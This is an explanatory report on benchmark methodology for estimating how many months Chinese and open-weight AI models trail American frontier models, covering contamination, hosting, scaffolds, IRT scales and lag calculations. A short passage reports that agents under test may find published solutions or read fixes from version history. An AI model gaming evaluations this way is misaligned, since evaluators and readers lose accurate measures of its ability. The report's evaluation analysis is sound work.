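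Developers can also train toward a benchmark without copying its questions. Cloutier and colleagues point out that developers can build practice environments that closely resemble a public test. The resulting skill may be genuine but narrow, and a search for copied questions would not detect this training. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on SemiAnalysis's own composite of benchmarks, but the firm's staff preferred Fable for daily work. This was partly, they said, because Anthropic's products are better, so their preference doesn't reflect model quality alone. Held-out tests with unfamiliar formats are the best available check on this kind of training.

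Answers can also leak during the test. CAISI distinguishes this from contaminated training data, since it can happen even with a benchmark written after the model's release. An agent may find a published solution online, or find the fix in the version history of the program it is supposed to repair. CAISI once found it had accidentally left a Cybench answer in a configuration file. Leaks help any model that finds them, and stronger agents may find more, which would lengthen the measured lag. Evaluators have to read transcripts of the agent's actions as well as the scores to catch these leaks.

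Keeping questions secret reduces contamination but prevents outsiders from checking the results. *LLM Olympiad* (2026) argues for a sealed exam, whose questions stay secret until the models have taken it. If evaluators then published the questions, anyone could repeat the test, but the evaluators would have to write a new one each time.

### Faulty hosting

Developers choose the servers that run their closed models, but anyone can host an open-weight model, and some hosts do it badly. China's best public models mostly have open weights, so testing on a bad host lowers Chinese scores and makes the measured lag longer.

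Epoch AI ran several open models on GPQA Diamond through different hosting companies, and every model's score varied by host. Some hosts refused requests because of rate limits, some returned empty or cut-off answers, and some allowed shorter answers than they advertised. Newer models fared worse than established ones. This is a problem for lag estimates because people mostly want to test a new model in its first days.

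A host can also save money by storing the model's parameters at lower precision, a technique called quantization. *Token Arena* (2026) compared 19 hosted versions of gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. The six low-precision versions scored 5.5 points lower than the reference on one mathematics test and 9.0 points lower on AIME 2025. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) found that switching the software that runs the model often changed accuracy by several percentage points, with the largest effects on reasoning models. Switching rarely changed which of two models scored higher unless their scores were already close.

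Private tests are especially exposed to hosting faults. The developer's own service is the natural standard for an open model, but evaluators who want to keep their questions secret may instead use an outside host that promises not to store data. The 17-benchmark analysis did this for its own private test and reports that Epoch AI and the evaluator METR do the same. Hosting faults may therefore account for some of the extra months of lag on private tests.

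The usual check is to reproduce one of the developer's published scores. Analysts can also compare a host's output with a full-precision copy's, because *Token Arena* found that the low-precision versions could be recognized from their answers alone. CAISI avoided outside hosts by running V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers. It used a low-precision version of GLM-5.2, apparently the one Z.ai offers its customers, and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that the lower precision had not hurt its performance much.

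### Token limits, agent software and prompts

Even a correctly hosted model can score below its ability if the evaluator doesn't draw out its full performance, a problem researchers call underelicitation. This lengthens the measured lag if it affects the Chinese model more than the American one, and shortens it in the opposite case.

CAISI gave each model up to a million "weighted tokens" per task on PortBench and the hacking challenges, and half a million on SWE-bench Verified. Output counts in full toward this limit, new input at 23%, and all input, including repeats, at another 2%. The same limit applies to every model, but it disadvantages those that need more tokens to reach the same answer. According to scaling01, Kimi K3 reasons less efficiently than US models, so a tight limit would probably lengthen its measured lag. An unlimited budget would hide this inefficiency, which is a real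 weakness because every extra token uses compute. If answers break off before the end, the evaluator can raise the limit until the score stops rising, and report the scores at both limits.

The agent software, or scaffold, gives the model its tools and instructions and passes the results of each action back to it. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold altered GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. Both effects are larger than the seven-point gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 in CAISI's table. DeepSeek used an in-house scaffold for V4 Pro, while CAISI used the same simple one for all models. A common scaffold makes the comparison fairer, but each developer's own scaffold shows more of what its model can do. Running both would show how much of the gap is due to the software. The interface between a program and the model can also affect scores.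 The Chinese developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on one agent test between its own interface and the standard one most evaluators use.

Prompts usually have smaller effects. Epoch AI tried different prompts and sampling settings with gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond and got averages from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance could explain on a test of 198 questions. But CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. On tests where the leading models are only a few points apart, that is enough to turn a tie into a clear deficit. DeepSeek also used a special mathematics prompt for V4 Pro that asked for a rigorous proof along with the answer. Giving one model its developer's prompt and the other a generic one favors the first model, so the evaluator should try both prompts on both models.

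It makes sense to check the explanations that are easy to test before attributing a low score to the model. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ranks possible faults by how easy they are to test and how much they changed scores in its experiments. Quantization ranks only fourth. The other faults include answers cut off by a length limit and scoring programs that extract the wrong part of the text.

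### Safeguards switched off on one side

In the July evaluations of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, CAISI and AISI tested the American models without their system-level safeguards, which are filters outside the model that block dangerous requests in the public versions. The Chinese models ran without added filters, as they would if someone downloaded them. All the models in the GLM-5.2 evaluation kept any tendency to refuse that they had learned in training.

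Switching off the American models' filters lengthens the measured lag in cyber ability compared with a test of what ordinary customers can use. With the filters on, an American model might have failed a hacking task because they blocked it, and China would have seemed closer than it was. Switching them off is right for comparing what the two countries' developers can build, but not for comparing what an attacker can get, since an attacker can run GLM-5.2 without filters but normally has to use Claude with them.

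Evaluators can identify refusals in the transcripts and count them separately from failed attempts. CAISI did this on ten exploit-writing tasks and found that GLM-5.2 never refused, so refusals cannot explain its low score there. Publishing the American models' scores with the filters on and off would show readers the lag in each case.

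## Placing models on one capability scale

The tests produce a table of percentage scores, usually with some missing. To work out how far a Chinese model trails American ones in time, an analyst needs a single score for each model, on a scale that also covers models from years ago. CAISI and Epoch AI both build such a scale with item response theory (IRT), a method from educational testing that estimates the test-takers' ability and the questions' difficulty together.

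### Problems with averaging percentages

Averaging each model's benchmark scores can rank models wrongly when they did not all take the same tests. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 72.1% across nine benchmarks, while GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, averaged 72.8% across eight. GPT-5.4 mini's average omits ARC-AGI-2, a hard test on which V4 Pro scored only 46%, because CAISI had technical problems running GPT-5.4 mini on it. On the eight tests they share, V4 Pro averaged 75.4% and scored at least as high as GPT-5.4 mini on every one.

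Most scores are missing when a comparison covers several years, because few people run old models on new tests or new models on old ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the ECI, covers 179 models and 38 benchmarks but includes only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations.

Subtracting percentage scores can also mislead, because the same gain in points can mean very different gains in the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). A model that improves from 50% to 60% multiplies its odds by 1.5, while one that improves from 89% to 99% multiplies them by about 12. A test also cannot separate models that all score near zero or near 100%. Ho and colleagues point out that OpenAI's first two GPT models would both score zero on FrontierMath, and that o1 and o3 would both get nearly perfect scores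 on WinoGrande, an old test of common sense.

### CAISI's model

CAISI assigns an ability θᵢ to each AI model i and a difficulty δⱼ to each task j. The probability that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The probability is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher, and 95% when it is three units higher. Each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds by e, about 2.7.

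Nobody can observe θ or δ directly, so a computer searches for the values that best reproduce the observed successes and failures. A task that only strong models solve gets a high difficulty, and a model that solves such tasks gets a high ability. The estimates use only the tasks that a model has attempted, so a model no longer improves its score by skipping a hard test. This also let CAISI estimate V4 Pro's hacking score from a subset of the tasks.

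This is the simplest version of IRT, called the one-parameter model because it describes each task only by its difficulty. CAISI chose it because it is simple and predicted scores well. It does not allow for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions or for faulty questions that even a perfect AI model would get "wrong".

CAISI fitted this model to 35 AI models and 16 benchmarks to make the chart behind its eight-month estimate. It gave equal weight to each of five domains and to each benchmark within a domain, so ARC-AGI-2 counted as much as the three mathematics tests together.

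CAISI reports ability in points like the Elo ratings used in chess, where 400 points correspond to a tenfold difference in odds. GPT-5.5 has 1260 points and V4 Pro has 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are about 14 times V4 Pro's (10^(460/400)). If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are 14 to 1, a success rate of about 93%.

The same 460-point difference produces different gaps in success rates on other tasks. GPT-5.5 should succeed 61% of the time on tasks where V4 Pro succeeds 10% of the time, a gap of 51 percentage points, but the gap shrinks to nine percentage points (99% against 90%) on tasks where V4 Pro succeeds 90% of the time. Each model's score has a margin of error of 28 points. If the two errors are independent, the true difference is probably between 420 and 500 points, which means GPT-5.5's odds of success are 11 to 18 times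 V4 Pro's.

The 14-fold odds ratio applies to single tasks, and the ratio is smaller for a benchmark as a whole. On ARC-AGI-2, GPT-5.5 scored 79% and V4 Pro 46%, so GPT-5.5's odds were only 4.4 times as high. Both ratios can be right if the benchmark mixes easy and hard tasks. For example, if V4 Pro solved half of the tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, it would average 50%, which is even odds. GPT-5.5, with 14 times the odds on every task, would average 80%, which is odds of four to one and so only four times V4 Pro's.

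### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Many benchmarks publish only a model's average score, not its result on each task. Ho and colleagues wanted to include them, so they applied the same idea to whole benchmarks:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D)).

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which CAISI's model does not include. The slope is how quickly the expected score rises as models improve. If a benchmark's tasks are all about equally hard, a small improvement lets a model go from failing most of them to solving most of them, so the slope is steep. If the tasks range from easy to very hard, the score rises slowly.

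Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates this with two benchmarks of the same difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI. ARC-AGI, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-2, has a slope of 0.21, and a model needs to gain about 13 ECI points to raise its score from 20% to 80%. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and the same improvement takes about 35 points. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near its difficulty better, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range.

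The formula alone doesn't fix the scale. Adding the same number to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving every slope. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by setting WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. For the published index, Epoch AI instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. These two scores have no margin of error by definition, and every other model's margin describes the uncertainty in its position relative to them. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so a model at 150 is not 15% better than one at 130.

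Epoch AI now fits the index with a Bayesian method, which gives each model a range of plausible values as well as a best guess. It includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores lie between 10% and 90%, where the tests are informative. The fit doesn't use release dates, compute or nationality, so any steady progress or steady Chinese lag in the index comes from the scores and not from an assumption about time.

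The table compares the two scales, using CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro and Epoch AI's scores as of September 2026. The ranges are 95% intervals for CAISI and 90% intervals for the ECI.

| Model | CAISI's score | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 (1232–1288) | 158.7 (156.4–161.5) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 999 (972–1026) | 155.0 (153.3–156.6) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 (772–828) | 149.2 (147.5–151.2) |
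| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 (703–795) | 149.3 (147.8–151.0) |

Both scales put V4 Pro well below Opus 4.6 and close to GPT-5, but they space the models differently. Opus 4.6 is 43% of the way from V4 Pro to GPT-5.5 on CAISI's scale and 61% of the way on the ECI. This may be partly because CAISI gives hacking a fifth of the weight, while the ECI includes almost no hacking tests. GPT-5.5 is far ahead of Opus 4.6 in hacking.

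ECI also has no equivalent of CAISI's rule that 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten, because the slopes differ between benchmarks. The 9.4 ECI points between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 imply about a sevenfold difference in those odds on ARC-AGI but only about a twofold difference on WeirdML.

The ECI doesn't require anyone to choose weights by hand, but its results still depend on which benchmarks it includes. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. A field with many published tests can therefore count for more than a field with few. The formula also cannot correct for training on the tests. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models optimize for benchmarks more aggressively than other developers do. If so, the index would understate their lag.

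Scores can also change after publication, since Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results arrive. In July 2026, scaling01 calculated a preliminary ECI of 155.5 for Kimi K3 from the first few benchmarks. By September, Epoch AI scored it at 157.3. The 1.8-point difference is within the margin of error but larger than the gap between some successive American frontier models.

The margins of error are widest at the frontier, where estimating the American lead requires the most precision. The 90% interval is 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5 and 3.8 for V4 Pro, because Fable 5 is farther from the GPT-5 anchor and fewer tests are still hard enough to measure it. The newest tests don't fully solve this problem. When nearly all models score close to zero on a benchmark, the data barely constrain the estimate of its difficulty, and Ho and colleagues suspect that their method makes that estimate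 too high.

The spacing between models also depends on the shape of the curve. Ho and colleagues replaced the S-curve with a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the data equally well. The two curves treat scores near the extremes differently, so the data cannot determine exactly how far apart two very strong models are.

### Weighted averages, votes and task lengths

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of evaluation results, with weights chosen by the evaluation company Artificial Analysis. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave 20% of the weight to GDPval-AA, in which AI judges compare models' work on professional tasks, 16% to Terminal-Bench and 6% to GPQA. None of the ten evaluations was a hacking test. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version has nine evaluations and gives 25% each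 to knowledge work, coding, science and a general category. An unchanged model's score can therefore differ between versions of the index.

The index is meant to reflect usefulness across a chosen mix of work, and its total is easy to break down by category. The machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka shows that the total can hide large differences between categories. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, scores 26.0 overall, but 40.6 in knowledge work and 13.0 in science.

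The index compresses gaps near the top because its total cannot exceed 100. As models approach that limit, the same improvement in odds adds fewer points. Converting the index to log-odds undoes this compression. When scaling01 used the index to predict ECI scores, the conversion reduced the average error by 37%.

Kimi K3's lag was much shorter on this index than on the ECI, and the different mix of tests explains this better than compression alone. The lag estimates compare Kimi K3 with the American models just above and just below it, and compressing or stretching a finished index does not change the order of the models.

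Arena's ratings come from people's votes on which of two models gave the better answer. A model gains points when it wins, and more when its opponent is highly rated. CAISI also reports an Elo-style score, but calculates it from models' results on tasks instead of head-to-head comparisons. CAISI's 460-point gap between GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro therefore does not mean that people would prefer GPT-5.5's answers 14 times out of 15.

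These ratings have no upper limit, but they can still understate the gap between two models. If most requests are easy enough for both, people have little reason to prefer one, and the votes split nearly evenly however much the models differ on hard problems. The ratings can also overstate the gap when voters prefer one model's style. A first place like Kimi K3's in front-end coding is good evidence of what users like, but weaker evidence of the ability to do research or break into a network. Epoch AI leaves such ratings out of the ECI because the index's formula needs scores between 0 and 1.

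METR's time horizon uses a more familiar unit, the time a person takes to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon does not necessarily work for two hours. METR estimates the horizon from software-related tasks, so it covers a narrower range of abilities than the ECI.

A doubling adds one hour to a one-hour time horizon and 20 hours to a 20-hour one, so gaps measured in hours are larger among the most capable models. On a logarithmic scale, every doubling is the same size, and the horizon agrees fairly well with the ECI. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. When the ECI launched, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling. If that still held in 2026, the 9.4-point gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 would mean that GPT-5.5 could handle tasks almost four times as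 long. Checking such a figure requires long enough tasks, which are expensive to create and to time with human workers.

### Is there a single ability?

CAISI's method and the ECI both assume that one number can describe a model's ability on every test. This works surprisingly well as a rough approximation. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. The median was 0.79 within a field and still 0.68 across fields.

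Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis, which finds the few weighted combinations of scores that explain most of the variation. The first combination gave positive weight to every major benchmark and explained about half of the variation. The second, which was much weaker, distinguished models that are good at agent tasks but poor at vision and mathematics. Claude models stood out on it so clearly that the author named it "Claudiness". The remaining combinations looked like noise.

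Other researchers have disagreed about the number of abilities. The *ADELE technical blog* recounts that in 2023 Burnell and colleagues found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modeling), while Ilić found only one. The answer depends partly on which models and tests are analyzed. A data set that runs from weak old models to strong new ones will show high correlations between test scores simply because newer models are better at nearly everything, even though two models released in the same month can have quite different strengths.

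CAISI's scores do not fit a single scale well. Opus 4.6 is 199 points above V4 Pro, which implies that its odds of solving any given task are about three times V4 Pro's. Yet V4 Pro scored higher on four of the nine benchmarks: all three mathematics tests and FrontierScience. Some of these differences are small enough to be chance, but a threefold advantage should not disappear on so many tests. GPT-5.5's 14-fold advantage also looks too large for SWE-bench Verified, where it scored 81% and V4 Pro scored 74%. A 14-fold advantage could produce those scores only if nearly every task in the benchmark is either very easy or almost impossible for both models.

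The Claudiness analysis offers two explanations for the general factor. One underlying ability may improve everything at once, or the abilities may be separate and developers improve all of them because customers want them all. If the second is correct, a follower with less compute could concentrate on the abilities that sell, such as coding, and neglect the rest. Its lag would then be short in some fields and long in others, so no single number would describe it well.

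Suppose a Chinese model equals the American leader in coding but is 400 points behind in hacking, and the two fields have equal weight and similarly informative tests. Fitting a single ability score to both fields would put the Chinese model about 200 points behind. For a task that the Chinese model solves half the time, that gap predicts that the leader succeeds 76% of the time. The leader's actual success rate would be 50% if the task is coding and 91% if it is hacking. The measured lag would depend on the release date of an older American model with the same overall score as the Chinese one, even though the older model would probably be worse at coding and better at hacking.

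Kimi K3 is a real example of such a model. It is strong in coding but weak in hacking and the hardest mathematics. Its weakness in hacking hardly affects its ECI because the index includes few hacking tests. CAISI's weighting would probably place it farther behind the frontier.

### The effect of equal domain weights

Percentage points are a crude measure, but they show which way CAISI's weights shift the result. V4 Pro was 39 points behind GPT-5.5 in cyber, 33 in abstract reasoning, 20.5 in software engineering, 5.5 in science and 2 in mathematics. The average across the five domains is 20 points. If the nine benchmarks had equal weight instead, the average would be 14 points, because the three mathematics tests together would count three times as much as the one cyber test. Without abstract reasoning, which CAISI had dropped by July, the domain average would be about 17 points.

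Even when the tests have equal weight, the harder ones largely determine the distance between the models in the IRT fit. V4 Pro scored 96% on two of the mathematics tests. On a task that V4 Pro solves 96% of the time, GPT-5.5's expected score would be only 99.7% even if its odds of success were 14 times as high. A near tie on such an easy test is therefore only weak evidence that the models are equally able. A few faulty questions could still lower GPT-5.5's estimated ability, because the formula would treat its "errors" on them as failures on easy tasks.

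Neither way of weighting is neutral. Equal domain weights make sense if an analyst has no reason to care more about mathematics than about hacking. Recalculating the scores with several reasonable sets of weights would show how much the ranking depends on the choice of weights.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cyber. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics tests as a typical model that scores 160 overall. Epoch AI had to add 34 benchmarks to produce the cyber score. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) used these scores to show that most generations of Claude have been better at software than their overall scores suggest. The scores cannot show whether coding is advancing faster than mathematics, however, because Epoch AI scales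 them so that every field improves at the same overall pace.

CAISI also fitted a cyber scale for the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which matched Claude Opus 4.6 on that scale. On the overall scale, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, which came out two months before Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 was therefore closer to the frontier in hacking than in general, the opposite of Kimi K3's pattern. But the cyber scale uses only four benchmarks, two of which CAISI lists as historical, so a change of tests could easily produce a two-month difference.

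## Turning a score gap into months

In Epoch AI's September 2026 scores, Kimi K3 has 157.3 points on the ECI, and Claude Fable 5, the American record holder when Kimi K3 came out, has 162.5. To convert this gap into months, an analyst has to decide when American models passed 157.3. No American record holder scored exactly that, so the date depends on the method. Analysts use four methods, which can give quite different lags for the same scores.

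### Matching the follower with an earlier model

The simplest procedure needs only scores and release dates:

1. List the leader's record-setting models, meaning those that scored higher than all its earlier ones.
2. Find the first of them that scored at least as high as the follower's model.
3. Count the time from that model's release to the follower's release.

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (GitHub user yaroslavvb, 2026) applied this rule to open-weight and closed models on the Artificial Analysis index. GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4, which had reached its level first. Among the 23 models that set a record for open weights, the lag ranged from 2.2 months (DeepSeek V4 Pro, matched with Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 9.8 months (DeepSeek V3, matched with Claude 3 Opus).

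Matching requires no assumption about how fast either side progresses, and anyone can check the result by comparing two named models. Some analysts use a variant that gives longer lags because it counts from the last leader model the follower has equaled, which is older than the first leader model that beats the follower. Epoch AI's comparison of China and the United States seems to use this variant. It treats scores within one point as equal and counts its longest lag, 14 months, from GPT-4's release.

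A small change in a score can also change the estimated lag by months. In May 2026, Epoch AI scored Z.ai's GLM-5.1 at 149.9, just under GPT-5's 150, so the first closed model at its level was GPT-5, which was eight months older. By September, Epoch AI had revised GLM-5.1's score to 150.9, above both GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, so its match is now Gemini 3 Pro, which is only 4.6 months older. A revision of about one point, well within the margin of error, cut the lag by more than three months. The lag fell so much because the top American score hardly moved between August 7 and November 17, 2025, and then rose by nearly three points in a day.

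### Interpolating between two models

An analyst can soften these jumps by using the leader models on both sides of the follower's score. Their release dates form a bracket around the lag. The analyst then draws a straight line between the two models and reads off the date on which the line reaches the follower's score. If the lower model scored s₁ on date t₁ and the upper one scored s₂ on date t₂, a follower's score of s corresponds to the date

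t = t₁ + (t₂ − t₁) × (s − s₁) / (s₂ − s₁).

Kimi K3's score of 157.3 falls between GPT-5.3 Codex (156.2 points, February 5, 2026) and GPT-5.4 Pro (158.6 points, March 5). It is 48% of the way from the lower score to the higher one, which corresponds to February 18. That is 4.9 months before Kimi K3's announcement on July 16.

The table does the same for three Chinese models, using Epoch AI's September scores. The last column compares each model with Epoch AI's trend line for the frontier. All lags are in months.

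| Model | Since the last record holder below it | Since the first record holder above it | Interpolated | Trend line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | 4.3 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | 10.4 | 8.5 | 9.1 | 9.2 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 5.3 | 4.4 | 4.9 | 5.1 |

The procedures nearly agree on Kimi K3 but not on R1. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 in September 2024, and o1 scored 142.7 in December. R1's score is about midway between them. Its interpolated lag of 2.7 months assumes that an American model had matched R1's ability by late October. No such model was public then, and we can't tell from the scores whether OpenAI had one internally, though it may have.

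The bracket's width depends only on how far apart the leader's releases were, so it is not a margin of error. Kimi K3's bracket is narrow because OpenAI released two record-setting models within a month, and it would be just as narrow if Kimi K3's score were very uncertain.

### Fitting trend lines

A third procedure fits a line to the scores and release dates of all of each country's record-setting models, then measures how far apart the two lines are in time. The fit is usually by least squares, which chooses the line with the smallest total squared error. CAISI drew such lines in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its estimate of an eight-month lag agrees with the result of matching the model directly to GPT-5.

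With straight lines, the conversion is short. Suppose the leader is G points ahead today and gains a points a year, while the follower gains b points a year. Going back x years lowers the leader's line by ax points. It was at the follower's present level when ax = G, so

backward-looking lag = G / a.

Going forward y years raises the follower's line by by points. It reaches the leader's present level when by = G, so

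forward-looking lag = G / b.

The two lags are equal only if a = b. With a gap of 7 points, a leader gaining 14 points a year and a follower gaining 10, the backward-looking lag is 6 months and the forward-looking lag is 8.4. The score gap grows by 4 points a year, so after one year it is 11 points and the backward-looking lag is 9.4 months. In general, the backward-looking lag changes by 1 − b/a years each year. If the follower is faster, it catches up after G / (b − a) years, provided both trends last that long.

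Epoch AI estimates that the ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. Models without reasoning, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, advanced by 6 points a year. At 14 points a year, one ECI point corresponds to about 26 days.

Confusing the two formulas can noticeably change a published figure. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's task lengths to estimate that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months. It reports that closed models handle tasks 1.74 times as long, and that task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. A ratio of 1.74 is 0.8 doublings, which take 4.4 months at the closed models' pace, so the figure is a backward-looking lag. But Mozilla presents it as the time open models will need to reach the closed models' level, which would take only 3.1 months at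 the open models' faster pace.

Another common mistake is to use the score gap to the leader's newest model as G. G is the distance between the two sides on the same day, and that model may already be weeks old. Kimi K3 was 5.2 points behind Fable 5, which is 4.4 months of progress. Fable 5 had been out for 37 days by then, which adds 1.2 months. It had scored half a point above the American trend line, which subtracts about 0.4 months. The total is about 5.1 months, as in the table.

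A single odd score has little effect on a trend line fitted to many models, and trend lines also show whether the lag is growing. scaling01 prefers them for these reasons, but admits that they hide real changes in pace and so could be unfair to a model like Kimi K3. In a short series, a single model can also change the trend a great deal. In scaling01's fits, Anthropic gains 25 points a year if Mythos Preview is included and 18.1 if it isn't.

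A smooth line for the frontier can be higher than the leading country's best score. On November 17, 2025, the best American model scored 150.3, while Epoch AI's line for the American frontier stood at 154.0. A Chinese model that also scored 150.3 would have seemed 3.2 months behind the line that day.

### Timing score thresholds

The last procedure works on a single benchmark, without a common capability scale:

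1. Choose a series of scores, for example every five percentage points.
2. Start a clock for each score when a leader model first reaches it.
3. Stop the clock when a follower model reaches the same score.
4. Record the length of the wait under the date of the follower's release.

The independent analysis of 17 public and private benchmarks used this procedure, which produces many measurements from the same data. Analysts can compare these across years or between kinds of test. Recording each wait under the date the follower caught up keeps unfinished waits from biasing recent results.

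The average of these waits measures how long American advantages lasted before a Chinese or other open model ended them, which is not quite the same as the lag of the follower's latest model. One release can end several waits at once, including some that started long ago. Kimi K2.5 ended a wait of about ten months on ARC-AGI-2, but it was less than ten months behind the frontier because it also passed higher scores that American models had reached more recently.

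The measured lag also depends on which models someone tested. It looks too short if nobody tested the first American model to reach 60%, and too long if nobody tested the first Chinese one. Indexes have the same problem. In October 2025, Epoch AI warned that the gap between open and closed models probably looked larger than it was, because newer open models such as MiniMax-M2 had too few scores to be placed on the ECI.

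Even with complete data, the side with more models tested, usually the closed one, has more chances to cross a threshold early by luck. Suppose five American models and two Chinese ones are equally good, and each ECI score has an independent standard error of 1.5 points, about the same as Kimi K3's. On average, the best American score will be about 1.7 points too high and the best Chinese score about 0.8 points too high. That 0.9-point difference would look like a lag of more than three weeks. Matching and trend lines have the same bias because they also rely on record-setting models. Analysts can reduce it by testing equal numbers of models from each side, or by repeating the calculation with scores drawn at random from each model's margin of error.

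### The Kimi K3 estimates of July 2026

scaling01 applied several of these procedures to Kimi K3 within days of its announcement, using a provisional ECI of 155.5. The results, in months, were:

| Procedure | ECI | Artificial Analysis index |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket between two American models | 4.4–5.3 | 1.2–1.6 |
| Interpolated | 5.3 | 1.5 |
| Distance between trend lines | 6.1 | 2.9 |
| Forward-looking, to Mythos Preview's level | 11 | not estimated |

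On the ECI, Kimi K3 again scored between the American models GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro. Its provisional score was barely above GPT-5.3 Codex's, so the interpolated lag was close to the upper end of the bracket. Epoch AI's later scores put Kimi K3 midway between the two models, which shortened the interpolated lag from 5.3 to 4.9 months but left the bracket unchanged.

On the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3 is bracketed by Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which came out 49 and 37 days before it. The trend-line lag on that index is almost twice as long. The two can differ because the trend-line lag measures the distance between two national trends, while the bracket measures the position of one model. A Chinese model that does better than the Chinese trend will have a shorter lag than the trend-line lag. scaling01 left open whether Kimi K3 was the start of a faster trend or an outlier.

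The estimated lag depends more on the index than on the procedure here. Switching from the ECI to the Artificial Analysis index shortens every backward-looking estimate by more than three months, while switching procedures on the ECI changes the lag by less than two months.

The table understates the uncertainty in Kimi K3's score. Its 90% interval on the ECI ran from 153.9 to 158.2, a spread of 4.3 points, or 3.7 months at 14 points a year. On Epoch AI's trend line, the lower end corresponds to a lag of 8.0 months and the upper end to 4.4. So the bracket of 4.4 to 5.3 months covers only a small part of the plausible range, which itself leaves out the errors in the American scores.

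Extending the Chinese trend line, scaling01 projected that it would reach 161 points, the estimated score of Mythos Preview, on March 7, 2027, 11 months after that model was announced. Kimi K3 appeared 3.3 months after the announcement, so on this projection Chinese developers would have needed another 7.7 months to match the score.

scaling01's 90% range for the whole wait is 8.7 to 14.4 months, but it treats Mythos Preview's score as known. In fact scaling01 had to convert that score from Anthropic's own version of the index, and put it between 158 and 166. Moonshot's models were gaining 13.8 points a year, and at that pace eight points take seven months.

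The forecast also depends on whether the analyst extends the trend for the whole country or for each company. Extending each company's own trend, Moonshot would need 8.6 months from the April announcement and Z.ai would need 8.8. China reaches a level as soon as one of its companies does, so if either of these forecasts is right, the national forecast of 11 months is too long. The national trend is drawn through the country's past records, so it cannot show that one company has recently begun to improve faster than the rest.

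Some analysts extrapolate the lag itself instead of the scores, which is riskier. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, a post by the AI company founder Dborin, got its date by extending the falling lag between open and closed models on the Artificial Analysis index until it reached zero. The post also noted that the average lag over 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months. When the date came, Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the closed frontier and Amazon's Ergo 177 days. Extending a falling lag in a straight line assumes that the follower will soon overtake the leader, and a few quick releases are weak evidence of that.

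### Why Epoch AI's eight points are only four months

In May 2026, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight points and four months since January. At 14 points a year, eight points should correspond to 6.9 months, not four. Epoch AI also compared the eight points to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out 8.5 months apart, so that comparison would imply an even longer lag.

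Most of the difference comes from what Epoch AI counts as catching up. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it found the most recent date on which the closed record holder was not significantly better than that day's best open model. It recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark scores, and counted the open model as having plausibly caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the recalculations. An open model that is probably worse can therefore still count as having caught up.

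Epoch AI also tried a stricter rule, which required the open model's best-guess score to be higher than the closed model's. The average lag then rose to six months, so the lenient rule accounts for two of the 2.9 months that seemed to be missing.

A drawback of this lenient rule is that less certain scores make it easier for an open model to count as equal. In the September scores, Kimi K3 is 1.2 points below GPT-5.4 Pro, and both have margins of error of more than two points. By best-guess scores, Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind when it was announced. Under the lenient rule, it would almost certainly count as equal to GPT-5.4 Pro. The next record holder, GPT-5.5 Pro, was released 2.8 months before Kimi K3, so the lag would be at most 2.8 months. More tests on Kimi K3 could lengthen that lag by narrowing its margin of error, even if its score stayed the same.

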